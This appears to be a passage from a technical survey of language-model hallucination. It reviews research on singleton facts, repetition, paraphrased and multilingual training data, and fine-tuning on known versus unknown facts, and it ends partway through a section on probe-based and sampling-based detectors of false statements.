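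Later training can also break the link between singletons and errors. A model that always answers "I don't know" makes no false statements, although it is badly calibrated if the training text usually gives an answer. In the birthday example, δ would be 1 and the bound would be negative. A question-answer database with a calculator would also avoid hallucination if it abstained on everything else. Real post-training also reduces calibration, but less drastically. OpenAI's charts, reproduced by Kalai and Vempala, show that GPT-4 was well calibrated on a multiple-choice exam before reinforcement learning and less so afterwards. How far post-training reduces guessing depends partly on whether its tests reward abstention.

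Giving up calibration does not by itself prevent hallucination. Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, study the probability that a model, calibrated or not, gives to statements outside its training data. They keep Kalai and Vempala's assumption that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true, and prove that a model that makes such statements will, with high probability, make false ones. More training data does not eliminate the problem if the model still makes statements outside that data. Under this assumption, the model has to stop making unseen statements, which it can do by abstaining.

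Results from recent models cast further doubt on how much singletons explain. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. It counted a fact as stored if the model could reproduce it when given either the original text leading up to it or a question with that text as context. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had stored 95–98% of the facts but could not recall 25–33% of them without extended reasoning. The standard for recall was strict, since the model had to be right most of the time on each of four questions, two of which reversed the fact. Rare facts were almost as likely to be stored as popular ones, but their recall rate was often more than 25 percentage points lower.

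Models seem to store facts like these but have trouble recalling them. Extended reasoning recovered 40–65% of the facts that a model had stored but could not recall directly. More repetition in training might also make facts easier to recall. But Wikipedia is a favourable case because developers tend to prioritize it in training. A model may not store a birthday at all if it appears only in one local obituary.

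### Experiments with controlled repetition

Miao and Kearns (2025) directly tested the relationship between singletons and hallucination in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, which PNAS published in February 2026. Kalai and Vempala appear to have reviewed this test of their own theorem, since the paper's listed reviewers have the same initials and affiliations.

The first experiments used *bigram* models, which choose each item in a sequence based only on the one before it. The training facts came from the film database IMDb, and each listed an actor, a co-star, a film, a director, a genre and a year. A bigram model can easily produce a false combination of these, because the year it chooses depends only on the genre. To control repetition, Miao and Kearns drew the number of copies of each fact from a Pareto distribution, which gives a few facts many copies and most facts few.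 They then trained each model on 10,000 sampled statements and had it generate another 10,000.

As the singleton rate rose from 0 to 100%, the hallucination rate rose roughly linearly from about 0 to about 50%. The bound allows a hallucination rate of 50% at a singleton rate of 100% because it subtracts miscalibration, which also increased with the singleton rate.

Miao and Kearns next kept the facts fixed and gave extra weight to some examples. In models trained on 5,000 statements, counting 312 of them (about 6%) one extra time halved the hallucination rate in some cases. The effect was strongest when many facts appeared only once. It disappeared as the extra weight spread to the whole corpus, since doubling every count leaves the probabilities unchanged.

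They then fine-tuned four language models from 2019, with roughly 60 million to 770 million parameters, on 10,000 invented biographies. Each biography gave a name, birth date, home town, college, major, job title and employer, in wording assembled from four templates. The singleton rate ranged from 15.5% to 99.8%. Models trained on sets with fewer singletons learned faster, hallucinated less and were more accurate.

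The best-known result comes from T5-Small, the smallest of the four, at a singleton rate of 27.65%. Two-thirds of the way through training, Miao and Kearns began to repeat 5% of the examples ten times, and the hallucination rate fell by about 40%. The result depended heavily on the type of model and the timing:

| Models | Repetition early in training | Repetition late in training | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
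| T5-Small and T5-Large | Little change | Fewer hallucinations | Little change |
| GPT-2 Medium and GPT-2 Large | 8–10% fewer hallucinations | More hallucinations | Little change |

T5 models have one component that reads the input and another that writes the output. GPT-2 models, like most current chatbots, process everything as a single sequence from left to right. The 40% reduction was in T5, whose design most chatbots don't use, and the same late repetition made the GPT-2 models worse. Miao and Kearns suggest that the way each design processes text explains these opposite results, but they did not test this.

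The hallucination rate measures biographies the model writes unprompted, choosing whom to write about, rather than its answers to questions about particular people. Repeating 500 of 10,000 biographies ten times makes them 5,000 of the 14,500 examples in each pass, or about a third. A model could hallucinate less by writing about those 500 people more often, without learning anything about the other 9,500. Miao and Kearns warn of this bias and compare it to "Golden Gate Claude", a version of Anthropic's model that kept mentioning the Golden Gate Bridge after researchers amplified one of its internal features.

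The paper's second measure, which is closer to ordinary use, is whether the model correctly completes the start of a sentence, such as a person's name followed by "birthday is". After the late repetition, T5-Small's error rate on these prompts dipped slightly and then stayed near its earlier level, while in the run without repetition it kept falling slowly. The paper's claim that repetition does not sacrifice accuracy is therefore true compared with accuracy just before the repetition, but not compared with continuing to train without it.

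For practical use, Miao and Kearns recommend repeating 15% of the examples five times in the final stage. They report reductions of up to 38% with 1.5 times the usual computation, and up to 62% with 2.5 times. This approach may be risky for GPT-style models, because late repetition harmed GPT-2.

The statistical evidence is also weaker than the introduction suggests. Miao and Kearns report there that hallucination fell significantly in six of eight configurations, but the significance tests in the main text compare patterns of miscalibration before and after repetition, not hallucination rates. They also chose the repeated examples at random. They expect better results from repeating only the singletons, but leave that experiment to future work.

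### Evidence from larger models

Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026) ran the closest test on larger models in *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*. They fine-tuned gpt-oss-20b and gemma-3-12b-it, open models from 2025 with about 20 billion and 12 billion parameters. One task was to propose the formula of a material with given properties, and the other was to propose an edit to a DNA sequence. For both tasks, they varied the singleton rate from 0 to 100% while keeping the number of examples fixed.

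A model can generate new statements that are true, which count as discoveries, as well as false ones. Kalai and Vempala assume that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true, which makes discoveries very unlikely. But in science, existing data can make some unseen statements more plausible than others. If the plausible statements a model generates have an average probability γ of being true, we can expect γ/(1 − γ) discoveries for each falsehood. We would expect one discovery per falsehood at γ = 0.5, but only one for every four falsehoods at γ = 0.2.

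When gpt-oss-20b was tested on materials from the same database snapshot as its training data, both kinds of new answer became more common as the singleton rate rose. This agrees with the finding on small models that more singletons bring more hallucinations. On materials that first appeared in a later snapshot, 98–99% of answers were new at every singleton rate, but a higher rate replaced some of the false answers with correct ones. With 16 attempts per material, the model found 21.3% of the targets at a singleton rate of 0% and 27.8% at 100%.

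Whether singletons (facts that appear only once in the training data) do harm seems to depend on what users will ask. A model that answers questions about a fixed set of records may benefit from repetition, while a tool that suggests new materials may benefit from many examples that each appear once. Users of such a tool also need a way to check its suggestions, because most will still be wrong.

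Uzunoglu and colleagues also raised the singleton rate from 0 to 40% while holding diversity constant. They defined diversity as the number of different chemical systems (the sets of elements in materials) divided by the number of examples, and drew 10,000 examples from the same 5,000 systems each time. Discoveries still increased. The first and third corpora in the table above differ in the same way. If a corpus is reported as "more diverse" in this sense, readers still cannot tell how many of its facts appear only once.

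After three or five passes over the whole training set in the second stage of training, calibration error rose with the singleton rate, and extra singletons no longer led to more discoveries. Additional passes helped when there were few singletons, but a single pass worked best when there were many.

These experiments are only a partial test of the theorem. In the materials task, a singleton is a chemical system that appears once, so a corpus without singletons has several materials per system but doesn't necessarily repeat any fact. The researchers also counted an answer as correct only if it matched the recorded target, so some "hallucinations" may be materials that would have met the requirements. Chemistry also has patterns that birthdays lack. Like Miao and Kearns's biography experiments, these changed only the fine-tuning data, so they don't show what would happen if a developer changed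 the singleton rate in a large model's pretraining corpus.

### Repetition and deduplication

Standard advice is instead to remove repeated passages from the training data. Lamba and colleagues expect this deduplication to reduce hallucinations on over-represented examples. The usual tools compute a short code, or hash, for each passage so that similar passages get similar codes, then remove the near-copies. Miao and Kearns dispute that deduplication always helps, because repetition reduced hallucinations in some of their experiments.

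Deduplication removes repeated passages, while the singleton rate depends on how often each fact appears, so the two conflict only when a fact is repeated through copies of the same text. Suppose ten websites carry the same press release, while ten newspapers write their own reports of another event. Deduplication would leave one copy of the press release, turning its facts into singletons, but would keep all ten reports. This disadvantages people whose details appear only in one widely copied text.

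Collecting more text may not solve the problem. Kalai and Vempala note that in many kinds of data, the share of items that appear exactly once stays constant as the dataset grows.

Too much repetition also has risks. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) gives a mathematical account of how a frequent association in pretraining can override evidence in the prompt. For example, a model that has read one drug's dose thousands of times might give that dose even when the prompt describes a similar but rarer drug. Gekhman and colleagues found that models hallucinated more once they had learned new facts in fine-tuning, so repeating unfamiliar facts at that stage may also be risky. Miao and Kearns add that heavy duplication could make models worse at tasks that depend on rules, such as arithmetic.

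A developer who wants to try repetition could proceed as follows:

1. Take a sample of the corpus, extract its factual statements and count how often each fact appears, treating different wordings as the same fact.
2. Remove copied passages, then count again to see which facts have become singletons.
3. Choose the facts that users are likely to ask about and add repetitions of those with low counts, in preference to a random selection.
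4. Train a second model for the same number of steps without the added repetitions. Comparing only with the model's own earlier state would hide any improvement that ordinary training would have brought.
5. Ask both models about repeated facts, unrepeated facts and facts absent from the corpus, and record errors and abstentions separately for each group.
6. Include prompts whose evidence contradicts a frequently repeated fact, to check whether the model still follows the prompt.

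## Varying the wording, sources and languages of the training data

A model can recite a sentence from its training data and still fail to answer a question about it. Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, showed this with biographies of 100,000 invented people, so the model could not have learned the answers anywhere else.

Each biography had six sentences, giving the person's birth date, birth city, university, major, employer and work city. The researchers drew each sentence from about 50 templates, with wordings such as "was born on" and "came into this world" for the birth date. They trained a model with 124 million parameters from scratch on all the biographies, then fine-tuned it on questions and answers about half of the people. They then asked it the same kinds of questions about the other half.

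### Why one wording is not enough

With one biography per person, and the six facts always in the same order, the model answered only 9.7% of the test questions correctly. It did not lack repetition. It had read every biography 540 times and could predict the start of almost every fact in the original text. A model with 682 million parameters also failed, after 1,350 passes. Allen-Zhu and Li then changed the biographies and kept the training settings the same:

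| Biographies of each person | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| One, with the facts in a fixed order | 9.7% |
| One, with the facts in a random order | 4.4% |
| Five wordings, fixed order | 41% |
| One wording, five random orders | 70% |
| Five wordings, each in a random order | 96.6% |

To find out why, they trained probes to predict each fact from the model's activations at different points in a biography. With one fixed biography per person, the probe identified the employer about 2% of the time until the word just before the employer's name, where its accuracy jumped to almost 100%. The model seemed to have tied the employer to the preceding facts, such as the birthday and university, rather than to the person. A question that contains only a name does not supply those facts. With five reworded and shuffled biographies per person, the probe could read all six facts before any appeared in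 the text.

This explains why the order matters so much, since the name is the only clue that always works if any fact can come first. Repeating the full name in place of "he" or "she" also helped. *Facts in Stats* (2025), a later study of controlled pretraining data, describes recall as possible only if the model has seen the fact in several templates. This is slightly too strong, since one wording in five different orders reached 70%.

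None of the fine-tuning answers was "I don't know", so when the model failed to recall a fact, it probably gave a false answer in most cases. The model also learned the facts even though they were invented, so rewording a claim in the training data makes it easier to recall whether or not it is true.

Developers may not need to reword all their training data. Allen-Zhu and Li added 100,000 "celebrities" to the data, each with five reworded and shuffled biographies, and fine-tuned the model only on questions about them. Accuracy on the original people, who still had one biography each, rose from 4.4% to 86.8%. In a more realistic version, with biographies written by the language model Llama, it rose from 10.0% to 76.3%. Adding a general text collection instead of the celebrities did not help, so the varied text apparently has to resemble the text it is meant to support. In *How do language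 models learn facts?*, Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) suggest that the effect may be unusually large here because the original people had only one biography each.

Another option is to include questions and answers in pretraining. When Allen-Zhu and Li did this for half of the people in their dataset, the model correctly answered 86.6% of questions about the other half, even though each person had only one biography. However, about four in five training entries were questions, far more than in an ordinary corpus.

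### Rewriting text on a large scale

Allen-Zhu and Li recommend rewriting rare but important text before pretraining. The work could go as follows:

1. Choose accurate documents whose facts users will need and the corpus seldom mentions.
2. Have a language model rewrite each one several times. *KItCAT* (2026) reproduces a prompt by Ovadia and colleagues that asks for new vocabulary, sentence structure and style at about the original length, and forbids the model to add, change or drop any fact. Nine variants of the prompt each ask for a different style.
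3. Ask for the sentences in a different order too, where the text still makes sense.
4. Compare the names, dates and numbers in each version with the original, and discard versions that differ.
5. Train a comparison model on the original documents repeated to the same total length. Otherwise a benefit of repetition could pass for a benefit of rewording.
6. Test both models with wordings that appear in neither corpus.

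The rewriting model can be small because it only has to restate the text it is given. *BeyondWeb* (2025) tested four rewriting models by mixing 10 billion tokens from each with 10 billion tokens of web text and training a new model on each mixture. The baseline scored 45.5% on general benchmarks. The best new model scored 49.9%, and its rewritten training text came from the rewriting model with the lowest benchmark score of the four.

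General benchmarks are a poor measure of how often a model makes false statements. *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (2026) systematically varied the prompt, the rewriting model and the source text, and used the best combination to build FinePhrase, a 486-billion-token dataset. Its measure of success combined factual knowledge, reading comprehension and reasoning into one score, which can rise without any improvement in factual knowledge.

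*Recycling the Web* (2025) comes closer. It used TruthfulQA, a set of questions that tests whether models repeat common human falsehoods. Adding rewritten text to high-quality web text raised the share of questions on which the model ranked the one true answer first from 18.5% to 21.3% at 3 billion parameters, and from 23.4% to 26.6% at 7 billion. Scores on a group of world-knowledge tests rose by 1.7 and 3 points, respectively. These gains are modest, and the models still ranked a false answer first on roughly three questions in four. The comparison also changed more than the wording, because the rewritten text was added to the corpus and was designed to be of high quality.

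Additional rewriting helps less and less if the versions resemble one another. *Learning Facts at Scale with Active Reading* (2025) measured this resemblance with Self-BLEU, which scores how many short word sequences the synthetic documents share. Plain paraphrases overlapped heavily with one another, as did generated questions. The more effective methods generally produced more varied text, but they also differed in other ways, so variety may not be what made them effective. Generated questions covered the facts best but led to worse results than the study's own method, which writes longer documents.

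Paraphrasing may add too little variety of topic. *Synthetic Mixed Training* (2026) observed that paraphrases vary in style but keep returning to the same themes. Its alternative, Focal Rewriting, gives the rewriting model a specific question and asks for a document that would help to answer it. With this method, accuracy rose faster as the amount of synthetic text grew, and the advantage held even when the synthetic text was more than 100 times as long as the original documents. A developer who already has a few dozen paraphrases per page would probably do better to write new questions about the page than to generate more paraphrases. *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025) describes a related approach that turns web pages into conversational questions and answers.

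### Learning new facts

Zucchet and colleagues tracked how small models of 44 million parameters learned facts over time from biographies of invented people. For each person, they held back some sentence templates from training and tested the models on those, so a model could not succeed by reciting its training text.

The models first learned how common each answer was. Their progress then stalled before they began to learn about individuals, and the length of the stall was almost proportional to the number of people in the data. During the stall, the models formed the internal connections that carry information from a name to a fact. When the researchers gave a new model these connections from a trained one, the stall disappeared.

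When a few people appeared often in the data, the model built the connections sooner, which shortened the stall, but it then learned the rarely mentioned people more slowly. The best schedule started with a small group and later included everyone equally often. The models did not retain facts they saw before the stall ended, so rare and important documents may be wasted at the start of training. In a further experiment described in *Facts in Stats*, facts injected during pretraining faded unless they were repeated from time to time. This is a reason to spread the rewordings of a document over the training run.

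Hallucination appeared at the same moment as knowledge. For a person it has never met, a model can do no better than to give each answer its overall frequency p(a). Its average loss, the penalty for poor predictions, is then the entropy

H = −Σ p(a) ln p(a),

which is about 4.6 for 100 equally common majors. Once the models began to learn about the people in their training data, their loss on strangers rose above H. They had started to make confident wrong predictions about people they knew nothing about, although with less confidence than for people they did know.

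Within a few hundred steps of fine-tuning on new people, the models lost much of what they had learned about the original people and had learned almost nothing about the new ones. The loss was greater when the fine-tuning set included more new people. Mixing some of the original biographies into the set helped the models recover later but did not prevent the initial loss. Fine-tuning on people from the original data caused no such loss.

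### Known and unknown facts in a fine-tuning set

Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, studied real facts and a larger model, Google's PaLM 2-S from 2023. They first had to establish which facts it already knew. They put each question to the model in ten prompts, each with four different example questions, and recorded its most probable answer and 16 random samples every time. This gave 170 answers per question and four categories. They then fine-tuned the model on sets of equal size from one category at a time:

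| Category | What the model did before fine-tuning | Share of the data | Test accuracy at the best stopping point | Test accuracy after 50 passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HighlyKnown | Most probable answer always right | 24% | 40.5% | 40.0% |
| MaybeKnown | Most probable answer sometimes right | 23% | 43.6% | 43.2% |
| WeaklyKnown | Only random samples sometimes right | 17% | 39.2% | 35.4% |
| Unknown | Never right | 36% | 37.5% | 25.8% |

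The test questions covered different facts from the training examples, so a fall in accuracy means the model got worse at using what it had already learned. Training on facts the model recalled unreliably worked better than training on facts it recalled perfectly. It improved the model's answers to other questions it had answered unreliably, with almost no loss on the easy ones.

Unknown facts did little harm at first because the model was slow to learn them. The harm came as they sank in. Across mixed sets, the researchers fitted the equation

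accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3 · (known examples learned / all examples) − 8.3 · (unknown examples learned / all examples),

with accuracy in percentage points. If the model learns unknown examples equal to a tenth of the set, the equation predicts a loss of about 0.8 points. The harm also spread to types of question that were absent from the fine-tuning set, so examples about where places are can lead to errors about who founded a company.

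Gekhman and colleagues think the model learns a habit of giving answers that its knowledge doesn't support. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) cites a finding that after a model learns new facts, the names in them become more probable even in unrelated contexts, which suggests a simpler mechanism. The paper also notes that earlier work mostly tested question answering with several types of knowledge mixed together, which makes the causes hard to separate.

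Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, showed that how a model hallucinates depends on the answers attached to unfamiliar questions in its fine-tuning data. They fine-tuned Llama 2 7B, a model from 2023, on multiple-choice questions. In one set, the correct answers to the unfamiliar questions were always B or C. The less familiar the subject of a new question was, the closer the model came to splitting its choice evenly between B and C. It had learned a blind guess that suited the unfamiliar training examples on average, and it used that guess on new questions about unfamiliar subjects.

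Fine-tuning can make "I don't know" a model's default guess on unfamiliar questions. When Kang and colleagues used that answer for the unfamiliar trivia questions in the fine-tuning set, the model abstained more often as new questions became less familiar. When they used it for the same number of randomly chosen questions instead, the model abstained as readily on questions it could have answered as on those it couldn't.

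Gekhman and colleagues tried the same relabelling on a training set in which half the examples were unknown to the model. At the best stopping point, the model answered 58.7% of the test questions and got 61.8% of those right. It gave about 36 correct answers and 22 false ones per hundred questions, compared with 43 correct and 57 false before relabelling. With a penalty of 1 point per error, the score rises from −14 to about 14. Accuracy on the attempted questions held steady through 50 passes of training.

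Rewards also affect whether a model guesses or abstains. In Kang and colleagues' reinforcement learning experiments, a correct answer earned 2 points and a wrong one lost 3. When abstaining also lost 3 points, the model guessed at unfamiliar questions. When abstaining scored 0, the model increasingly abstained. Under that scoring, answering gains points on average only if the model is more than 60% likely to be right.

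For a developer who is choosing a fine-tuning set, these experiments suggest the following steps:

1. Put every candidate question to the base model several times, with different example questions in the prompt, and sort the facts by how often it answers correctly.
2. Include plenty of facts that it gets right only some of the time.
3. Remove the facts it never gets right, or change their answers to "I don't know". Do not add "I don't know" to other questions to reach a quota.
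4. Measure accuracy on separate questions during training and stop when it peaks.
5. If the model must learn new facts, prefer further pretraining on reworded documents, with old material mixed in, or supply the facts through retrieval.
6. Sort the facts again for every new base model, because what one model knows may be new to another.

The last step matters most when a stronger system writes the examples. Gekhman and colleagues cite an experiment in which fine-tuning on answers written with the help of retrieved documents made a model less factual than fine-tuning on answers written from a model's own memory. The answers based on documents probably contained more facts that were new to the fine-tuned model.

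Gekhman and colleagues needed more than 15 million model runs to sort one dataset of short questions. They left longer texts, such as biographies and medical explanations, which contain many facts at once, to future work. They tested only one model, as did Kang and colleagues in their experiments on short answers. Even so, Meta used the idea for Llama 3 in 2024, aligning the model's fine-tuning examples with what it had learned in pretraining.

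### Why copies are not independent sources

Accurate accounts can outweigh an error only if the sources reached their conclusions separately. Suppose ten web pages date the opening of a bridge to 1950 and three date it to 1952. If nine of the ten copied the tenth, there is one independent source for 1950 and there may be three for 1952. If each independent source is right 80% of the time, and the two years were equally likely beforehand, the odds in favour of 1952 are

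(0.8/0.2)³ : (0.8/0.2)¹ = 64 : 4,

or 16 to 1. A model that simply matches the frequencies in the text would give 1950 a probability of 10/13, or 77%.

Deduplication would bring this down to 25%, but only if the nine copies are nearly identical. The large-scale rewriting described above makes copies that deduplication would miss, so five paraphrases of a page should still count as one source. A developer can record where each synthetic document came from and trace important claims to their origin. Taking in more of the open web also gives attackers a way to get their own text into the corpus.

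Labels may help a model tell sources apart. In a later part of their series, *Physics of Language Models* (2024), Allen-Zhu and Li put the name of the source website, such as wikipedia.org, in front of each training text. The model then stored significantly more knowledge, because it learned which sites were rich in facts and prioritized them. This matters because capacity is limited, and they estimate that a model can store about 2 bits of knowledge per parameter. But the experiment measured how much the model stored, so a content farm full of precise but false dates might also score well.

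### Languages, regions and rare topics

Translation can work as a form of rewording. When Allen-Zhu and Li used French translations to vary training data that had one biography per person, accuracy rose from 9.7% to about 40%. The experiment measured the effect of changing the language mix, but it used small models and invented people, so it does not establish how much Swahili text a developer would need to reduce a chatbot's errors in Swahili.

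The evidence cited here about real corpora is only correlational. Lamba and colleagues report analyses in which model outputs reflected the values of English-speaking, Protestant European societies more than those of other traditions. They attribute this to the dominant culture of the training data, but the analyses didn't examine errors. Calderon and colleagues did examine errors and found that models recall rare facts less often than popular ones, but they did not test whether adding text about the rare facts improved recall.

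Before buying text in another language, such as Swahili, a developer can ask the model the same questions in English and in that language. If the model answers correctly in English but not in Swahili, it has stored the fact but doesn't reliably retrieve it when asked in Swahili, so translations of existing documents might be enough. If it answers incorrectly in both, the training data may lack the fact, and the developer needs new sources, preferably local ones.

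A developer could directly test the effect of adding a language by training several models on the same number of tokens, each with a larger share of the English text replaced by Swahili. One version of the test should use translations of documents already in the corpus, and another should use original Swahili documents. If only the original documents reduce errors, the benefit came from their facts, not the language. The developer should also test the models on English questions, because they may miss facts that were in the removed text.

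### Variety in the output and inside the model

Even a varied corpus does not guarantee varied answers. Wu and Farnia (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Capture the Diversity in their Training Data?*, compared three families of open models, OLMo, Pythia and GPT-Neo, with the text that had trained them. They took the first three to five tokens of a passage, had the model write the next two to four, and measured how varied these continuations were beyond what the openings already explained. The measure is a conditional entropy,

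H(Y | X) = H(X, Y) − H(X),

where X is the opening and Y the continuation. They calculated it from the similarity between samples and converted it into an effective number of distinguishable outputs.

| Model family | Training text | Random sampling | Most probable token every time |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo | 339 | 297 | 219 |
| Pythia | 263 | 242 | 176 |
| GPT-Neo | 260 | 239 | 179 |

Always choosing the most probable token necessarily reduces variety, because the same opening always gets the same continuation. Sampling randomly from the model's probabilities allows a fairer comparison with the training text, and the sampled outputs were still 8–12% less varied.

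A few tokens of text are not enough to determine whether the lost variety was true or false. For a question with one right answer, less variety is an improvement if the model settles on that answer, but harmful if the correct account is in the minority. In the bridge example, a model that always gives its most probable answer would give 1950 every time, and the three pages with the other date would have no visible effect. Wu and Farnia also propose a correction that generates several outputs and gives more weight to neglected ones. That may suit creative writing better than factual questions, where the neglected outputs include many errors.

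"Diversity" can also refer to the parts of a model. Chakrabarti and Balachundhar (2025), in *Neural Diversity Regularizes Hallucinations in Language Models*, sent each input through several parallel streams of one small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, and combined the results. Each stream had its own small set of trainable parameters, and a penalty during training discouraged the streams from computing the same thing. If P streams have errors with variance σ² and an average correlation ρ, the variance of their average is

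σ² · ((1 − ρ)/P + ρ).

Four streams cut the variance to a quarter if their errors are unrelated, but identical errors leave it unchanged, just as ten copies of a web page are no better than one.

The paper claims 14.6% fewer hallucinations on average across six benchmarks, and up to 25.6% fewer, but these percentages are relative increases in benchmark scores. The largest increase was on a test of summaries, where the score rose by 25.6% to 0.502, which implies that it started at about 0.400. If the gap between the score and 1 counts as errors, the error rate fell from about 60% to 50%, a reduction of 17%. On three of the four tests of factual knowledge, a single stream did best, and on the fourth the gain was only 0.8%.

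This pattern fits the method's purpose. Chakrabarti and Balachundhar mainly address answers that stray from the supplied text, and they expect better factual recall only where the obstacle is related errors inside the model rather than missing knowledge. The streams also share the same underlying model, so if its corpus repeated a false date, each stream is likely to produce that date, and averaging their results will not correct it.

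## Detecting false statements from a model's internal activity

Training data cannot prevent every false statement, so a developer may also want to catch errors as the model writes them. The model's activations sometimes differ between a recalled fact and a guess, even when both read equally well, and a probe can learn to detect this difference. The probe needs access to the model's internals, which developers and users of open models have but customers of a closed chatbot do not.

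In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) trained probes to flag invented names, dates and citations in long answers. The probes score each token as the model generates it.

### How to build a probe

Their work illustrates each step:

1. Generate answers with the model that the probe will monitor. The researchers used an existing set of 2,280 factual prompts and a new set about ten times as large, covering general topics, famous people, citations and court cases. They asked for as many specific details as possible, which gave the model many chances to make mistakes.
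2. Label each claim as true or false. Claims are hard to match to exact words, so the researchers labelled *entities* instead, such as a person, a date or a citation. Claude Sonnet 4 searched the web for each one and marked it as supported, not supported or lacking information. The last two counted as hallucinations.
3. Record the activations at every token in one layer of the model. They chose a layer about 95% of the way through.
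4. Train the classifier. A linear probe computes p = σ(w · h + b), where h is the token's activation vector, training sets w and b, and σ converts the result to a number between 0 and 1. The highest p among an entity's tokens is the entity's score, because in "born in 2002" only the final digits may be wrong.
5. Set a threshold using answers that were not in the training set. A lower threshold catches more false statements but also flags more true ones.
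6. Test the probe on new kinds of question. Here, these were medical questions and mathematics problems.

Labelling is the weakest step. A human annotator agreed with 84% of a sample of 50 labels. When the researchers inserted 904 errors into Wikipedia passages, the labelling system found 729 of them (81%) but also flagged 15.8% of the unchanged entities. The system also labels a true but obscure fact as a hallucination if its web search can't confirm it. The probe may learn these mistakes, and a test that uses the same labelling system won't fully reveal them.

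The researchers also built a stronger version, called a LoRA probe, that adds small trainable adjustments to the model's layers. These adjustments can change what the model writes, so the researchers recommend a training penalty that keeps its output close to the original. With this penalty, the probe for an 8-billion-parameter model still detected errors well, and the model's score on a general knowledge test did not fall.

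### Results on long answers

Researchers usually report a detector's performance as *AUROC*, the chance that it gives a randomly chosen false item a higher score than a randomly chosen true one. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The table gives results for Llama 3.3 70B, an open model that Meta released in 2024.

| Detector | Long factual answers | Long medical answers | Trivia questions | Mathematics problems |
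|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty about the next token | 0.71 | 0.65 | 0.84 | 0.69 |
| Agreement between repeated answers | 0.71 | 0.60 | 0.81 | 0.79 |
| Linear probe | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.95 | 0.86 |
| LoRA probe | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.98 | 0.88 |

The probes had no training on medical or mathematics answers, so these results show that they transfer to new subjects. The LoRA probe also scored 0.89 on long factual answers from Llama 3.1 8B, and between 0.87 and 0.90 on three other open models with 7 to 24 billion parameters.

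Linear probes transfer better from long answers to trivia than the reverse. On trivia, probes trained only on long answers scored less than 0.05 AUROC below probes trained on trivia. When probes trained on trivia were tested on long answers, the gap was about 0.10. Much of the earlier research used short questions because they are easy to label, so its results may overstate how well a probe would work on a biography or a medical explanation.

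A probe can also check text from a different model if the developer runs that text through the model the probe was trained on. In Obeso and colleagues' tests, checking another model's text this way usually lowered AUROC by only 0.02 to 0.04. A customer of a closed chatbot could therefore use an open model as a detector, at extra cost. Probes on larger models worked better, but they also had more trainable parameters, which may explain part of the difference.

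AUROC does not say how many warnings will be correct. On long factual answers, the LoRA probe for Llama 3.3 70B found 72.3% of false entities at a threshold that also flagged 10% of true ones. Suppose an answer contains 100 claims, of which 20 are false, and the same rates apply to whole claims. The average counts would be:

| | False claims | True claims | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 14.5 | 8 | 22.5 |
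| Not flagged | 5.5 | 72 | 77.5 |
| Total | 20 | 80 | 100 |

About 64% of the warnings would be correct, and about 7% of the claims without a warning would be false, compared with 20% of all claims. The warnings could help an editor decide what to check first, but the other claims would still need checking before publication.

The same probe would be much less useful for a model that rarely makes mistakes. If 0.8% of claims are false, the rate reported for GPT-5.2 Thinking, 1,000 claims would include eight false ones. The probe would find about six of them and wrongly flag 99 true claims. The developer would need a stricter threshold, which would miss more errors.

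Obeso and colleagues also used the score to make Llama 3.3 70B abstain. On SimpleQA, the model normally attempted about 80% of the questions and answered fewer than 30% of those correctly. The researchers stopped an answer as soon as any token's score crossed a threshold and replaced it with "I don't know". This made the remaining answers more accurate, but reducing hallucinations meaningfully also removed about half of the correct answers. They conclude that the probes are not yet reliable enough for production use.

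Probes that focus on entities can also miss false claims about real ones. If an answer wrongly states that a real drug treats a real disease, neither name is invented, so the probe may have nothing to flag. The labels sometimes covered whole phrases, which included some of these errors, but the probes did not target them.

### Checking whether repeated answers agree

Sebastian Farquhar's method, which compares several answers to the same question, needs neither labels nor access to activations. The system samples a number of answers and puts two in the same group if each implies the other. It then computes the *semantic entropy*,

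SE = −Σ p(C) log₂ p(C),

where p(C) is the share of answers in group C. If ten answers all mean the same thing, the entropy is 0. If they split evenly between two meanings, it is 1, and if all ten differ, it is about 3.3. A high value suggests that the model is guessing.

Uncertainty-based detection is known to miss errors that a model makes consistently. *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection* (Li, Dai and Li, 2026) measured how often such errors occur by asking Llama 3 8B each of a set of reading-comprehension questions ten times. For about 12% of the model's hallucinations, all ten outputs were identical. The entropy of these outputs is 0, the same as for a fact the model knows perfectly, so no threshold can separate the two. The share of hallucinations that kept the same meaning in different words may be even higher.

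To address this, they fine-tuned models to give more varied answers, hoping that guesses would then differ in meaning while known facts would differ only in wording. For Qwen2.5 7B on trivia questions, AUROC rose from 0.732 to as much as 0.839, but ordinary fine-tuning without the extra variety also raised it to 0.803. On the reading-comprehension questions, Mistral 7B did better with ordinary fine-tuning (0.749) than with training for varied answers alone (0.710), although combining two forms of diversity training reached 0.755. Much of the improvement therefore seems to come from fine-tuning itself.

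Repeated sampling also takes several times as much computation as generating one answer, while a probe works during normal generation. A probe does not compare outputs, so in principle it can catch an error that the model repeats every time, provided the model's activations still contain a sign that it lacks the fact.

### Features for known and unknown names

A probe gives a score without explaining what it has detected. To look for an explanation, researchers can use a *sparse autoencoder*, a separate small network that breaks each activation vector x into parts that are easier to interpret. It first computes a list of feature strengths,

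a(x) = JumpReLU(x W₁ + b₁),

where JumpReLU sets every value below a learned threshold to zero. It then reconstructs the activation vector as a(x) W₂ + b₂. Training minimizes

‖x − reconstruction‖² + λ · (number of active features),

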